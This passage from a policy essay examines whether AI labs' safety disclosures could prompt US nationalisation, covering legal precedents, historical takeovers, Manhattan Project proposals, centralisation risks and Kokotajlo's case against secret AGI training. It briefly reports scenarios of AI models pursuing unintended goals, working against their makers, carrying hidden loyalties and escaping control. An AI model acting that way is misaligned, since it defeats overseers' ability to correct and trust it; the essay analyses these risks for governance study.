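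Biden's order used these powers for a second reporting duty. It told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Biden's notice to Congress, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, tied this duty to an existing emergency over foreign hacking. Such reports would help a president use emergency powers, because they document the foreign involvement that the law requires. A lab's test results would help much less unless they showed that a foreign power was using the model or had stolen it.

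The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets defence agencies inspect patent applications and have the patent office order an invention kept secret if publishing it would harm national security. More than 6,000 of these orders are in force. The inventor cannot publish the invention or get a patent while the order lasts, but can claim compensation. The power applies only to inventions in patent applications, so it does not cover training methods that a lab keeps as trade secrets, even if the lab files a safety report.

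Officials can ordinarily classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. They could classify their own analysis of Northgate's report, but that would not make Northgate's research secret. But if Northgate accepted a classified contract, the secrecy rules would cover its work under that contract. Officials impressed by a report might offer such a contract, which is one way disclosure could lead to soft nationalisation with the lab's consent.

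New legislation could go much further. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the only owner of bomb material and of nearly all the plants that could make it. It also made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone, including a private scientist, produced it. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) treat this secrecy rule as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research. They think Congress would have to pass a new law first, because courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides something so important.

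The precedent is an imperfect guide to nationalisation because in 1946 the government already owned the bomb programme, and the law mostly kept private companies out. Under a similar AI law, the government would have to take working businesses from their owners.

Public reports would do more than confidential ones to help pass such a law, because hundreds of members of Congress have to agree on a statute and most would never see a confidential report to Commerce. When Congress passed the 1946 Act, the bombing of Hiroshima was public knowledge and anyone could read the Smyth Report. A president acting alone under existing powers needs only a few well-informed officials, so confidential reports are more likely to matter in that case.

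### What stands in the way

In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman didn't use the Defense Production Act, which still allowed some seizures then, because the government considered its procedure too slow. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no power to seize the mills without authorization from Congress. The companies got their mills back, and the strike went ahead.

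Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case has become the usual test. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had considered and rejected a general seizure power in 1947. Under this test, even an alarming disclosure from a lab gives the president no additional legal power. If Congress passed a reporting law and openly refused to include a takeover power, a president who seized a lab anyway would be in much the same position as Truman.

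The courts might still act too late. Truman held the mills for almost eight weeks, and their owners lost little by waiting. A government that held a lab for eight weeks could copy its model weights, and a court could not easily undo that by ordering the lab returned to its owners.

The government would have to pay for a lab even if it seized it lawfully, because the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. In a 1949 case about a laundry that the army had taken over during the Second World War, the Supreme Court held that the owners were owed compensation for their customer base as well as for the plant and machinery. By the same reasoning, taking over a lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars would be extremely expensive, and a contract would be much cheaper for a government that only wants to use a model.

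The right to compensation can also protect the information in a report. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets a company gives to a regulator can count as property. If the law promised confidentiality and the regulator then disclosed the secrets or used them in ways the promise ruled out, the company could be entitled to compensation. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted when the law made no promise. A clear promise of confidentiality in a disclosure law could therefore make it costly for the state to reuse a lab's secrets, though it wouldn't stop officials from acting on what they learned about the model's abilities.

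The First Amendment's protection of speech limits the government's power to impose secrecy on AI labs more than its power to control them. Mark and Scher think this protection probably covers AI research and algorithms but not model weights. An order stopping researchers from publishing would count as a "prior restraint", a ban on speech before it happens. Courts presume such bans are unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A lab's own evidence that a published method would let amateurs build a weapon could help the government meet that standard. The First Amendment would not prevent the military from buying a model or commandeering chips.

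The staff may be the hardest part of a lab to take. The government cannot force civilian researchers to keep working, and California, where most of the leading labs are based, does not enforce noncompete agreements. jhallard argues that much of a lab's knowledge exists only in the heads and working habits of a few people, many of them already rich. In jhallard's hypothetical scenario, the government forces Anthropic to make a model stop refusing certain military work. A few senior researchers resign, the others slow down, investors and customers leave, and the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

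This thought experiment comes from one former insider and assumes that employees would object. Some might stay because they were patriotic, or because the government had put competitors' chips under the same programme and left them nowhere better to go. The argument also weakens as AI does more of the research, because the lab would depend less on staff who could resign. But it is a good reason to doubt that a hostile takeover would speed up AI development in its first year.

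### Two takeovers

Some past American takeovers lasted much longer than Truman's. In December 1917, with the country at war and freight trains jammed across the eastern states, President Wilson took control of the railways. A 1916 law let the president do so in wartime. A new federal agency ran the competing lines as one system. The companies stayed privately owned and got their railways back in March 1920, after the government had lost more than $1 billion.

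The railways had been filing compulsory reports with a federal regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, since the late 1880s, and the commission urged unified operation shortly before Wilson took them over. The railways' reports made the takeover easier to carry out, because Congress promised each company its average income from the previous three years and the commission already had the figures. The reports are very unlikely to have caused the takeover, since anyone could see the stuck trains and the war had made the problem urgent.

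Radio is a closer precedent for the worry about AI. After the *Titanic* sank in 1912, Congress passed a law to regulate radio, partly so that ships could call for help. The law required stations to get a federal licence, and every licence had to allow the president to take control of the station in wartime, with compensation. When the United States entered the war in April 1917, the navy took over the commercial stations it wanted and closed the others.

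The takeover also sped up the development of radio. Radio companies had been blocking one another with patents, especially on the vacuum tube, which amplified signals. The navy promised to protect its suppliers from patent claims, so they could combine the best designs, and factories began making tubes in large numbers. After the war the navy asked Congress for permanent control of radio but did not get it, and the stations were back in private hands by 1920. But naval officers had encouraged General Electric to set up the Radio Corporation of America, which bought the largest radio company and brought the main patents together.

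A safety law therefore came first, followed by a takeover, faster development and a merger. But the law contributed mostly through the wartime clause in the licences. The navy ran its own stations and knew what radio could do, so it didn't need reports from the companies to want their stations.

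## June 2024 to July 2025: proposals for a single state project and whether it would go faster

The US government had legal means to control an AI lab well before anyone forecast in detail that it would use them. The best-known forecast is *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. It predicted that the government would start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

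Aschenbrenner expected AI to move quickly from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a critique of such plans, quotes his view that states which have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". He expected officials to be slow to notice and then suddenly take fright, as many governments did over Covid in early 2020. They would move a few hundred researchers to a secure site and build a computing cluster costing about a trillion dollars. The labs might join more or less voluntarily, through defence contracts or a joint venture, and keep their shareholders.

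This forecast fits the worry about disclosure well, because the takeover starts when officials understand what AI can do. But they mostly learn this from public evidence, such as AI products that do skilled work and the huge sums companies earn from them. A confidential report like Northgate's could alarm them some months earlier. The essay itself was a disclosure made without a reporting duty, in which a former insider told the public what people at the labs expected.

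### Control without a single project

Two months later Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, argued that soft nationalisation was more likely than a new Manhattan Project. They predicted that the government would add one form of control after another as its security concerns grew, and take full ownership only as a last resort.

They described thirteen sets of "policy levers". Three concern management: monitoring a lab, directing its daily work, and drawing it into government projects. Four are operational limits on what a lab may develop, whom it may serve, how customers may use its models and how it uses its computing power. Another four cover staff vetting, control of research findings, cybersecurity and the containment of dangerous models. The last two are government shareholdings and special rules for profits or taxes. The government would choose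 a package that settles its concern but is mild enough to get past courts and politicians.

Cheng and Katzke doubted that the US government would go further, partly because of the cost. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion in 2024, and the chip designer Nvidia was worth about $3 trillion. Companies such as Google had also built their long-term plans around their AI labs, so the government could not easily remove the lab without damaging the rest of the business.

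They expected officials to tighten control as AI proved important to national security. But two of their example scenarios start with news from abroad that a safety report from an American lab would not contain. In one, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of American researchers with salaries in the tens of millions of dollars. In the other, set in 2029, US intelligence agencies learn of Chinese breakthroughs in military AI.

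A commenter objected that the proposal treated AI as a normal technology, and that the government would find a way round the legal and economic obstacles if it became very worried about superintelligence. The reply was that the government wants control over particular things, such as hacking and weapons development, and doesn't need to own a lab to get it. Officials might also, according to the reply, take three to five years to become as concerned as AI researchers already were, and would try milder measures in the meantime.

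Transparency rules would shorten those years. Officials who learn sooner might adopt stronger measures sooner, or they might have time to try milder ones before they panic, and so never reach the crash programme that Aschenbrenner foresaw. Cheng and Katzke's list also suggests that more control would not necessarily mean faster development. Most of the thirteen sets of levers would restrict a lab or leave its pace unchanged. Government projects and control over computing power are the most likely to speed it up.

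### The call for an AI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted the government to give AI, cloud and data-centre companies long-term contracts and to give their supplies the highest priority rating for defence orders, but it did not ask Congress to seize any labs.

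The commission made the recommendation mainly because of China, though it offered little evidence that China had a comparable programme. It had no role in receiving the confidential reports that labs were then sending to the Commerce Department, so a body close to Congress could call for a race without learning anything from a transparency rule. This is evidence that rivalry and public information are enough to prompt such a call, but we don't know what the commission's members would have said after reading a report like Northgate's.

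Katzke and Futerman wrote the next month that the recommendation had not significantly influenced military or industrial policy. They also wrote that most American politicians wanted a general technological lead over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. But the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 left the labs in private hands and promised them less regulation and faster permits for data centres. It also told the Pentagon to seek agreements giving it priority access to companies' computing power in a national emergency. Such agreements would be soft nationalisation through contracts rather than a merger.

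### What a merger would add

Barnett and Scher write that the US government could create a national project by nationalising the labs, building a separate project or forming a partnership with companies. A separate project would compete with the labs for chips and researchers, so it might slow them down. The case for faster development is stronger if the project absorbs the labs, because it could then use all their resources.

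The gain in computing power is the easiest to estimate. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield puts the training run for GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Belfield thinks a run 10,000 times larger is possible by 2030, which would require training runs to grow about 3.7-fold a year for seven years.

If five equal labs pooled their chips, the merged project would have five times as much computing power as each had before. A single lab whose computing power grew 3.7 times a year would take about 15 months to grow that much. But labs are not equal, and if the largest already had half of the combined chips, the merger would only double its supply, which is equivalent to about six months of growth. The gain would also come only once. After that, the project could grow no faster than the supply of chips and electricity allowed.

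A state could also help build larger computing clusters. Belfield expects that the largest training runs of 2030 might need five gigawatts, about as much electricity as a city of a million people uses, and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Few companies could risk that much on one cluster. A government can borrow more, and it can make land, permits and power lines easier to get. But it can do all this for private labs too, as the Action Plan proposed, so the gain from a takeover is only the help that the companies would not otherwise have got.

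Sharing methods would save time as well. Each lab keeps its best training techniques secret, so a lab may spend months on a problem that another has already solved. After a merger, the labs could combine their techniques and run each experiment once. Nobody outside the labs knows how much work they duplicate, so this gain is hard to measure.

### What would slow it down

Security would probably delay a state project more than anything else. According to Belfield, staff at a highly secure government site may need to be citizens, sometimes by birth, and have no close relatives in hostile countries. Vetting can cover their finances, sexual preferences and drug use, and they may need permission to travel to a conference. They may work in small, windowless rooms, without their own phones or the usual office software. Belfield expects such rules to severely affect recruitment, retention and the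 speed of research.

If a government expropriated a lab, employees would also have less reason to stay, because many hold much of their wealth in company shares. Government procurement also tends to be slow. Belfield's own model for a joint AI project is the F-35 fighter programme, which is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

The labs would also stop competing with one another, so they would no longer have a reason to hurry to finish before a domestic rival. If the project stopped selling products, it would lose the income and customer feedback that help labs improve their models.

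A rough calculation compares these losses with the gain from pooled chips. Suppose the merger gives the project a head start of 1.2 years, as with the five equal labs. If the labs would have reached some ability in three years, the project has 1.8 years of work left at the labs' pace. At 60 percent of that pace, it would also take three years. The table gives this break-even pace for nearer and more distant goals.

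| Time the labs would have needed | Break-even pace with no disruption | Break-even pace after losing six months to reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 40% | 53% |
| 3 years | 60% | 72% |
| 6 years | 80% | 87% |

This is too simple, because it treats computing power as the only cause of progress, but it does suggest that a merger is more likely to speed up developments that already seem close. A state that takes over when AGI seems two years away can lose a lot of time to bureaucracy and still get there first, while one that takes over when AGI seems six years away has to be nearly as efficient as the labs.

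The balance may also shift as AI does more of the research, because more chips would then mean more artificial researchers. A late merger with willing labs therefore seems likely to bring AGI forward, though an early or hostile one could easily delay it.

### Racing at home and racing with China

In a December 2024 analysis for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared one Western project with several. Speed was one of several questions they considered. They described the analysis as a rough research note and were unsure whether centralising would be good or bad. They told readers who were very confident that it would be good to be less confident.

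A single project would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps by less than it seems. Teams inside the project might still race each other, and regulation could restrain separate labs without merging them. Competition can also make labs safer, because they look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research partly to seem more responsible than their rivals.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Hadshar and Davidson point out that developing AI faster could leave more time for safety. Suppose the United States is a year ahead of China and a merger extends its lead to 18 months. The United States could then spend six months making its systems safe and still be a year ahead. But if China responds with its own merger and gains the same six months, the lead stays at a year and both countries reach dangerous AI sooner.

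A larger lead helps only if a government that set out to beat China is willing to pause. Hadshar and Davidson thought China would probably speed up and try harder to steal American models, so they expected centralising to intensify the race between the two countries.

### Theft and concentrated power

The case for state control is stronger on the theft of model weights. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend than several labs, and could draw on the government's intelligence agencies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites RAND, a research organisation, as finding that without government help, private companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights. According to Belfield, no lab in 2024 met the third of RAND's five security levels, which is likely to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

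If a model can help people make biological weapons, keeping it from most thieves is valuable even if the most capable spies still get it. Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to do more to limit the spread of dangerous models in general than to prevent theft by China, which would have the skill to attack the project and a stronger motive than if the labs were separate. A very large project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate labs did. The government could instead require strong security at several private labs and help them pay for it. The risk of theft is therefore a good reason for the state to get involved, but a weaker reason to merge the labs.

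Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded that centralising would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. Rival labs can spot each other's wrongdoing, including attempts to build hidden loyalties into a model. They also sell their best systems to keep up with each other, which gives other people access. A single project could keep its best model for itself, and would probably work closely with the president. Hadshar and Davidson feared that a small group could use such a model to stage a coup.

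A government could try to prevent this by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. It could also limit the project's right to earn money, buy media companies or lobby politicians. But a later government could drop these rules, whereas competition restrains separate labs without their consent. Hadshar and Davidson had not seen a plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own safeguards.

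Hadshar and Davidson also rejected the argument that people might as well help design a good single project because one is inevitable. Rising costs could reduce the number of labs but still leave more than one. For example, if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. To stop a leading lab from pulling too far ahead, a government could make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power of its best one. Hadshar and Davidson expected the government to become heavily involved for security reasons, but thought contracts and partnerships could meet its needs.

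### Seven safety features

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a September 2025 report by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, proposes seven features meant to make such a project less dangerous if it happens. It takes no position on whether the government should centralise AI.

| Feature | What the project would do |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical teams report at regular intervals, after set increases in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed ability |
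| Pause protocols | Any technical employee can halt a training run, but longer pauses need more senior approval |
| Board oversight | Civilian experts, with legal powers from Congress, approve or block large training runs and risky internal uses |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks safety practices, and another estimates the chance of a catastrophe |
| Geopolitics division | Staff who don't build the AI track rivals' progress and plan for crises |
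| Verification project | A separate team develops ways to check that countries keep to agreements limiting AI |
| Automated research plan | The board limits the authority of AI researchers and how much they may speed up the work |

Several of these address problems from earlier arms races. For example, keeping the intelligence staff apart from the builders is meant to stop the builders from exaggerating a rival's progress to justify going faster. For urgent warnings, the report suggests copying a US system for sending critical intelligence to the president. Such messages had taken nine and a half hours to arrive, and within a year of the system's start they took under an hour.

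The first feature is a transparency rule inside the state. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to set reporting thresholds well below the point at which it would have to stop, so that leaders hear of a dangerous ability early. Disclosure would therefore still be needed after the state took over a lab, though the takeover would change who has to disclose and might leave the public knowing less.

The evidence behind the list is thin. Hastings-Woodhouse drew on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, but doesn't say how many there were, how they were chosen, what they were asked or which of them supported which feature. The report also mentions four main priorities for the project but lists only three. The list is best read as one researcher's informed proposal, and much of its support comes from practices in nuclear power, aviation and manufacturing.

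A government project that followed the proposal might well be slower than the labs. Before each major stage, technical teams would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the next step is acceptably safe, and a supermajority of the board would then have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet make a convincing safety case for AI much more advanced than today's, and accepts that the rules would delay AGI.

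Unlike a private lab, a government can set the same stopping point for all AI work in the country, so no lab has to fear that a less careful American competitor will overtake it. But the government would still fear China, and civilians might not have the power to stop a programme founded to win a race.

### A project shared with allies

Belfield proposed a different kind of merger, a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading companies. The allies would include the Netherlands, where ASML makes essential chipmaking machines, and Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced chips. Members would first agree on a pilot project, build a computing cluster and train one leading model. If that went well, they would expand the project, merge the remaining projects into it and later use it to support agreements with rivals such as China.

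Belfield ranks this allied project against a private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile competition and preventing misuse, but last on feasibility. The national project comes first only on security. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, but the reasons are plausible. Allies and companies would want to know when a large training run was due to start, so one leader could not easily use the project for a surprise attack. China might then fear it less.

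Belfield considers full nationalisation very unlikely, partly because of the cost. A partnership, by contrast, lets the companies profit and so keeps their cooperation. Allies have some bargaining power. If the United States shut them out, they could try to build a project without it, using Dutch and East Asian chip technology and cheap electricity from Canada, France or Scandinavia. Belfield admits this would be a poor second choice, since several of these allies depend on the United States for defence.

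An allied project might move more slowly than a national one, because members would have to agree on who pays, who gets access and where to build. But it would be less likely to lose its chip supply. Forethought has since studied international projects in more detail, including one modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that Western countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. That model treats AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon.

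### Objections to racing

Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, responded to the commission's recommendation by calling an AGI race a "suicide race". He argued that AI better than people at research could improve itself very quickly, and that nobody knew how to control it, so the winning country would have built something no country could command. He wanted the United States to build powerful but narrower tools for science, industry and defence.

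Aschenbrenner's answer to this kind of objection was that if private labs are racing anyway, a well-guarded government project with a clear lead might be the only one with enough time to work on safety. This argument holds only if the lead is real, the government is willing to use it for safety work, and the extra time helps. Whether it would help is uncertain if controlling superintelligence takes a scientific breakthrough, since nobody can schedule one.

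Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also make the race more dangerous. Supporters of racing assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons. If so, China would have reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. Losing control of such a system would threaten the country that built it, and keeping control would give a few people power over everyone else in that country.

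They model the choice as a "trust dilemma". Suppose two countries each get 10 points if both hold back, and 1 point each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets 0. Each country then does best by doing what it expects the other to do.

With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. That supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race. But if racing alone were worth 9 points instead of 2, the threshold would rise to 50 percent. A leader who feels confident of controlling superintelligence might well value winning that highly.

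Their paper also has an example in which racing makes sense. The United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build it, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cared only about its own survival would build it. Inspections that cut the risk from China to 5 percent would reverse the decision, as would test results that raised the risk of losing control to 30 percent. The content of labs' disclosures could therefore matter as much as whether they disclose anything. Evidence that a model is powerful makes superintelligence look more valuable, but evidence that its makers can't control it makes building it less attractive.

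*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a formal model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Such models show that a race isn't inevitable, but not that real governments hold the beliefs that would prevent one.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that rivals would sabotage a Manhattan Project for AI. They might begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. The paper calls this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", because each country could wreck the others' attempts to dominate. If the prediction is right, even a well-funded, well-run state project might not speed up AI development. A single large cluster would also be an easier target than several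 smaller ones.

This kind of deterrence needs each side to see what the other is doing and to know which steps would provoke an attack. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, replied that the proposal would need changes to meet the conditions for deterrence. A government might also hide its most important work, spread it across many sites or doubt that its rival would risk war. A state that has been sabotaged may also respond by racing harder.

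*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Because so many advanced chips come from Taiwan, that war could set American AI back by years and undo whatever the state project had gained by pooling chips.

### Is AI like the bomb?

By 2026 critics were questioning the comparison behind all these plans. The comparison matters for transparency rules because people interpret new information using the comparisons they already have in mind. An official who thinks of AI as a bomb will probably treat Northgate's report as news of a weapon, while one who thinks of it as unsafe software might ask for a fix.

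Gibbons accepts that the comparison is useful in one respect. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the head of an AI lab can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But the harm from AI would come later, through the many people who use the model, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. Gibbons concludes that the US government needs time to deal with the dangers, which is hard to combine with a crash programme.

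In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) objects that comparing AI to the Manhattan Project ignores money. Private investors are paying for AI, and much of the American stock market depends on its success, whereas cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have caused a crash. In a Chinese version of the argument, published by Caixin as *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026), Tooze writes that AI grew out of the technology and business of search engines and advertising. Tooze also notes there that the White House has compared its Genesis Mission, a programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research, to the Manhattan Project.

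Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, searched Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb for the reasons scientists kept working on something they thought could destroy humanity. Tallarita found those reasons eerily close to the ones AI developers give today, and concluded that people will very probably build superintelligence if it is possible.

Tallarita and Tooze could both be right, since Tallarita is writing about why people build dangerous things and Tooze about who pays for them. Funding probably matters more for nationalisation. A president who seized the leading labs now could quickly wipe out a large part of the country's savings, which is a strong reason to prefer contracts and also a reason not to slow the labs down.

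## October 2024 to July 2026: the argument that openness prevents a secret state project

Some supporters of transparency think a lab and a few officials are most likely to build an unchecked state AI programme when nobody else knows what the lab's models can do. The best-known advocate of this view is Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and policy at OpenAI until April 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, a research group.

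### Four kinds of disclosure

In October 2024 Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, a policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center, proposed four measures in the Time article *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*. They had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had just vetoed. But both feared that a company could build a world-changing system that only it and a few senior officials knew about.

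Under their first measure, a lab would tell the public when it first saw a model reach a major new ability, as defined in the lab's own safety plan. The lab would not have to explain how it achieved this, and the federal AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the lab. Labs would also publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, and their safety cases with sensitive details removed. A regulator would not have to approve the safety cases. The last measure would legally protect employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks. Labs could adopt these measures voluntarily, or a government could require them.

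Under the first measure, the public and every defence official in the country would hear about Northgate's hacking model in March instead of June. Anonymity wouldn't protect Northgate for long, because only a handful of labs could have built such a model. The measure would therefore protect against a secret takeover only if, without it, senior officials would have found out about the model and the public would not.

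Kokotajlo thought this was likely. In a 2024 podcast interview about the proposal, The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, he predicted that a very large company would end up joined to the executive branch of the US government. It might not sell its best AI, because it would have all the money it needed. He expected the few people in charge to have more complete control over their AI systems than any dictator has had over an army.

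Ball shared the fear of concentrated power but thought regulation could add to it. If the government regulates a lab, Ball said, the lab's leaders and national security officials will go to the same parties and join the same group chats. The lab will then come to see itself as part of "American power projection". Regulation could lead to soft nationalisation in this way even if no report alarms anyone. This argument counts more against inspections and private briefings than against a duty to publish, because a lab can publish without getting to know any officials.

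The proposal did include some government-only disclosure. Ball and Kokotajlo wanted whistleblowers to report privately to a government body, such as the Justice Department or the AI Safety Institute, since an employee often can't prove a claim without revealing company secrets.

### The argument from secrecy

Kokotajlo set out the full argument in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (Kokotajlo, 2025), an essay published that April. It runs roughly as follows:

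Premise 1: There is a good chance that a lab will train AGI before 2030.

Premise 2: The lab will keep it secret for months while using it to speed up its own research.

Premise 3: The lab's leaders will tell the White House but hardly anyone else.

The fourth premise is that a few dozen people will have to make the AI safe, and that a similarly small group of executives and officials will decide which of their warnings to act on.

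The conclusion is that this group will probably either lose control of the AI without realising it or, if the AI obeys them, hold unprecedented power over everyone else.

Kokotajlo guessed that labs were announcing new abilities about three to nine months after achieving them. He thought leaders would want to wait longer to announce AGI, because they would fear public anger, competitors speeding up and being shut down. Secrecy would also get easier as AI took over the research, since fewer people would need to know.

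Labs' conduct at the time gives this some support. Transformer's 2025 article *We need to know what's happening with AI* reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results, and that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without the usual safety document. Labs that are slow to describe released models seem unlikely to volunteer much about internal ones. One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay doubted that there would be much to hide, because outsiders can guess what a lab a few months ahead is working on. But a guess about research direction is a weak basis for a public objection, and executives can dismiss it as hype.

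Kokotajlo argues that even lab leaders who cared only about their own power would want to tell the president about the project. If they kept it secret and an employee exposed it, the White House might shut it down. If the president already knew, and believed that China must not get the technology, the same employee would look like a traitor. The White House could also tighten security and discredit leaks. It would be reluctant to consult many outside experts, because each of them might talk.

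In this account, the lab brings in the state as a partner, without a reporting law or a seizure of the lab. It is less clear whether the partnership would speed up development, because it would remove the threat of a shutdown but the extra security would slow the researchers down.

Kokotajlo's precedent is the Manhattan Project. Its leaders hid it from Congress, partly because they feared Congress would stop funding it, but they failed to hide it from Soviet spies, so Stalin knew more about the bomb than most American legislators did. The project is a good example of secrecy working better against a government's own critics than against its rivals, but a weaker example of how a secret state project starts, because the government ran the bomb programme itself and did not need anyone to invite it to take part.

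The essay is least precise about what happens next. Kokotajlo expects that the AI will most likely have goals its makers didn't intend, and that its makers will believe it doesn't. A footnote gives rough odds for several kinds of failure and seems to leave about a 15 percent chance that everything goes right. But the odds add up to 95 percent and don't match the essay's list of failures, so they only indicate how pessimistic Kokotajlo was.

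The essay's recommendations go further than the proposals of 2024. A lab would publish its best internal results on all the abilities that matter once its models reached a set score on certain tests. It would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models it was using internally. Employees could criticise the safety case on social media without asking permission. Kokotajlo was less sure of these policies than of the danger, but thought they could bring ten to a thousand times more brainpower to checking whether the AI was safe. The lab would still keep the model weights secret, so that terrorists could not run the model without its safeguards.

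A reply under the essay argued that openness would not help. If developers honestly told the president what they had, the commenter wrote, the president would end up with all the power, through crude nationalisation or subtler pressure. If they told the public and tried to set up a democratic process, the government would notice and take control of that too. This assumes that officials would fully believe in superintelligence and that courts, Congress and the lab's own staff could not stop them. Those checks may well be weak, but secrecy weakens them further because nobody outside the project knows there is anything to stop.

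### How it happens in "AI 2027"

The same month, Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AGI might arrive. A fictional American lab, OpenBrain, builds a series of models called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, while a Chinese lab, DeepCent, tries to catch up. OpenBrain slows down in one of the story's two endings.

| Date in the story | Who learns what | What the US government does |
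|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | OpenBrain briefs a few dozen officials on Agent-2, which Chinese spies already know about | Considers nationalisation, but only adds security rules to OpenBrain's defence contract |
| May | The president sees an early Agent-3. British testers do not, because their agreement covers only public releases | Continues to tighten security, including clearances for staff |
| July | OpenBrain announces AGI and sells a smaller model, but keeps its best one | Lets OpenBrain continue, although rival labs want rules to slow it |
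| August | The White House sees that AI now does most AI research | Makes a plan to give OpenBrain its American rivals' data centres |
| October | A whistleblower tells the *New York Times* that Agent-4 may be working against its makers | Puts officials on a committee that oversees OpenBrain |
| November, slowdown ending | Outside safety researchers have joined the project | Closes five rivals' AGI projects and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain |

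Parts of the story closely match the worry about disclosure. When OpenBrain briefs officials on Agent-2, they are most interested in its hacking ability, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. A staff member writes a memo on the president's options, including nationalisation. But OpenBrain gives this briefing voluntarily, to stay on good terms with the only people who can stop it. The president decides against a takeover because advisers from the technology industry warn that it would ruin a valuable company.

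In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, the labs merge only after the leak. The committee votes 6 to 4 to reassess, and OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with a safer but less capable model. China starts to catch up. To protect the American lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act to raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. The rival labs' leaders agree not to sue and to accept nominal payments in return for places in the merged project. Without their cooperation, the government might well have lost months in court.

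So in a story co-written by the leading advocate of openness, a public disclosure is followed by soft nationalisation and consolidation. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence later in the ending with the merger, though, in April 2028 rather than December 2027 in the ending where it races on. The merger makes up some of the time lost to safety work. Belfield estimated a growth rate of about 3.7 times a year for training runs, and at that rate 2.5 times as much computing power is worth about eight months.

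The writers chose each event, so the story isn't evidence of what a real government would do. They also say that the slowdown ending is not their recommendation. The story is useful because it shows that one disclosure can both increase state control and delay dangerous AI, a possibility that people who worry about transparency rules tend to overlook.

### Are rivals already racing as hard as they can?

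Kokotajlo used to share the fear that openness would make rivals speed up, but by 2025 had concluded that they would be "racing pretty much as hard as they can regardless", and that the Chinese government would learn the important facts by spying. Safety cases would do little to help Chinese researchers anyway, since an argument that a model is safe doesn't include instructions for building it.

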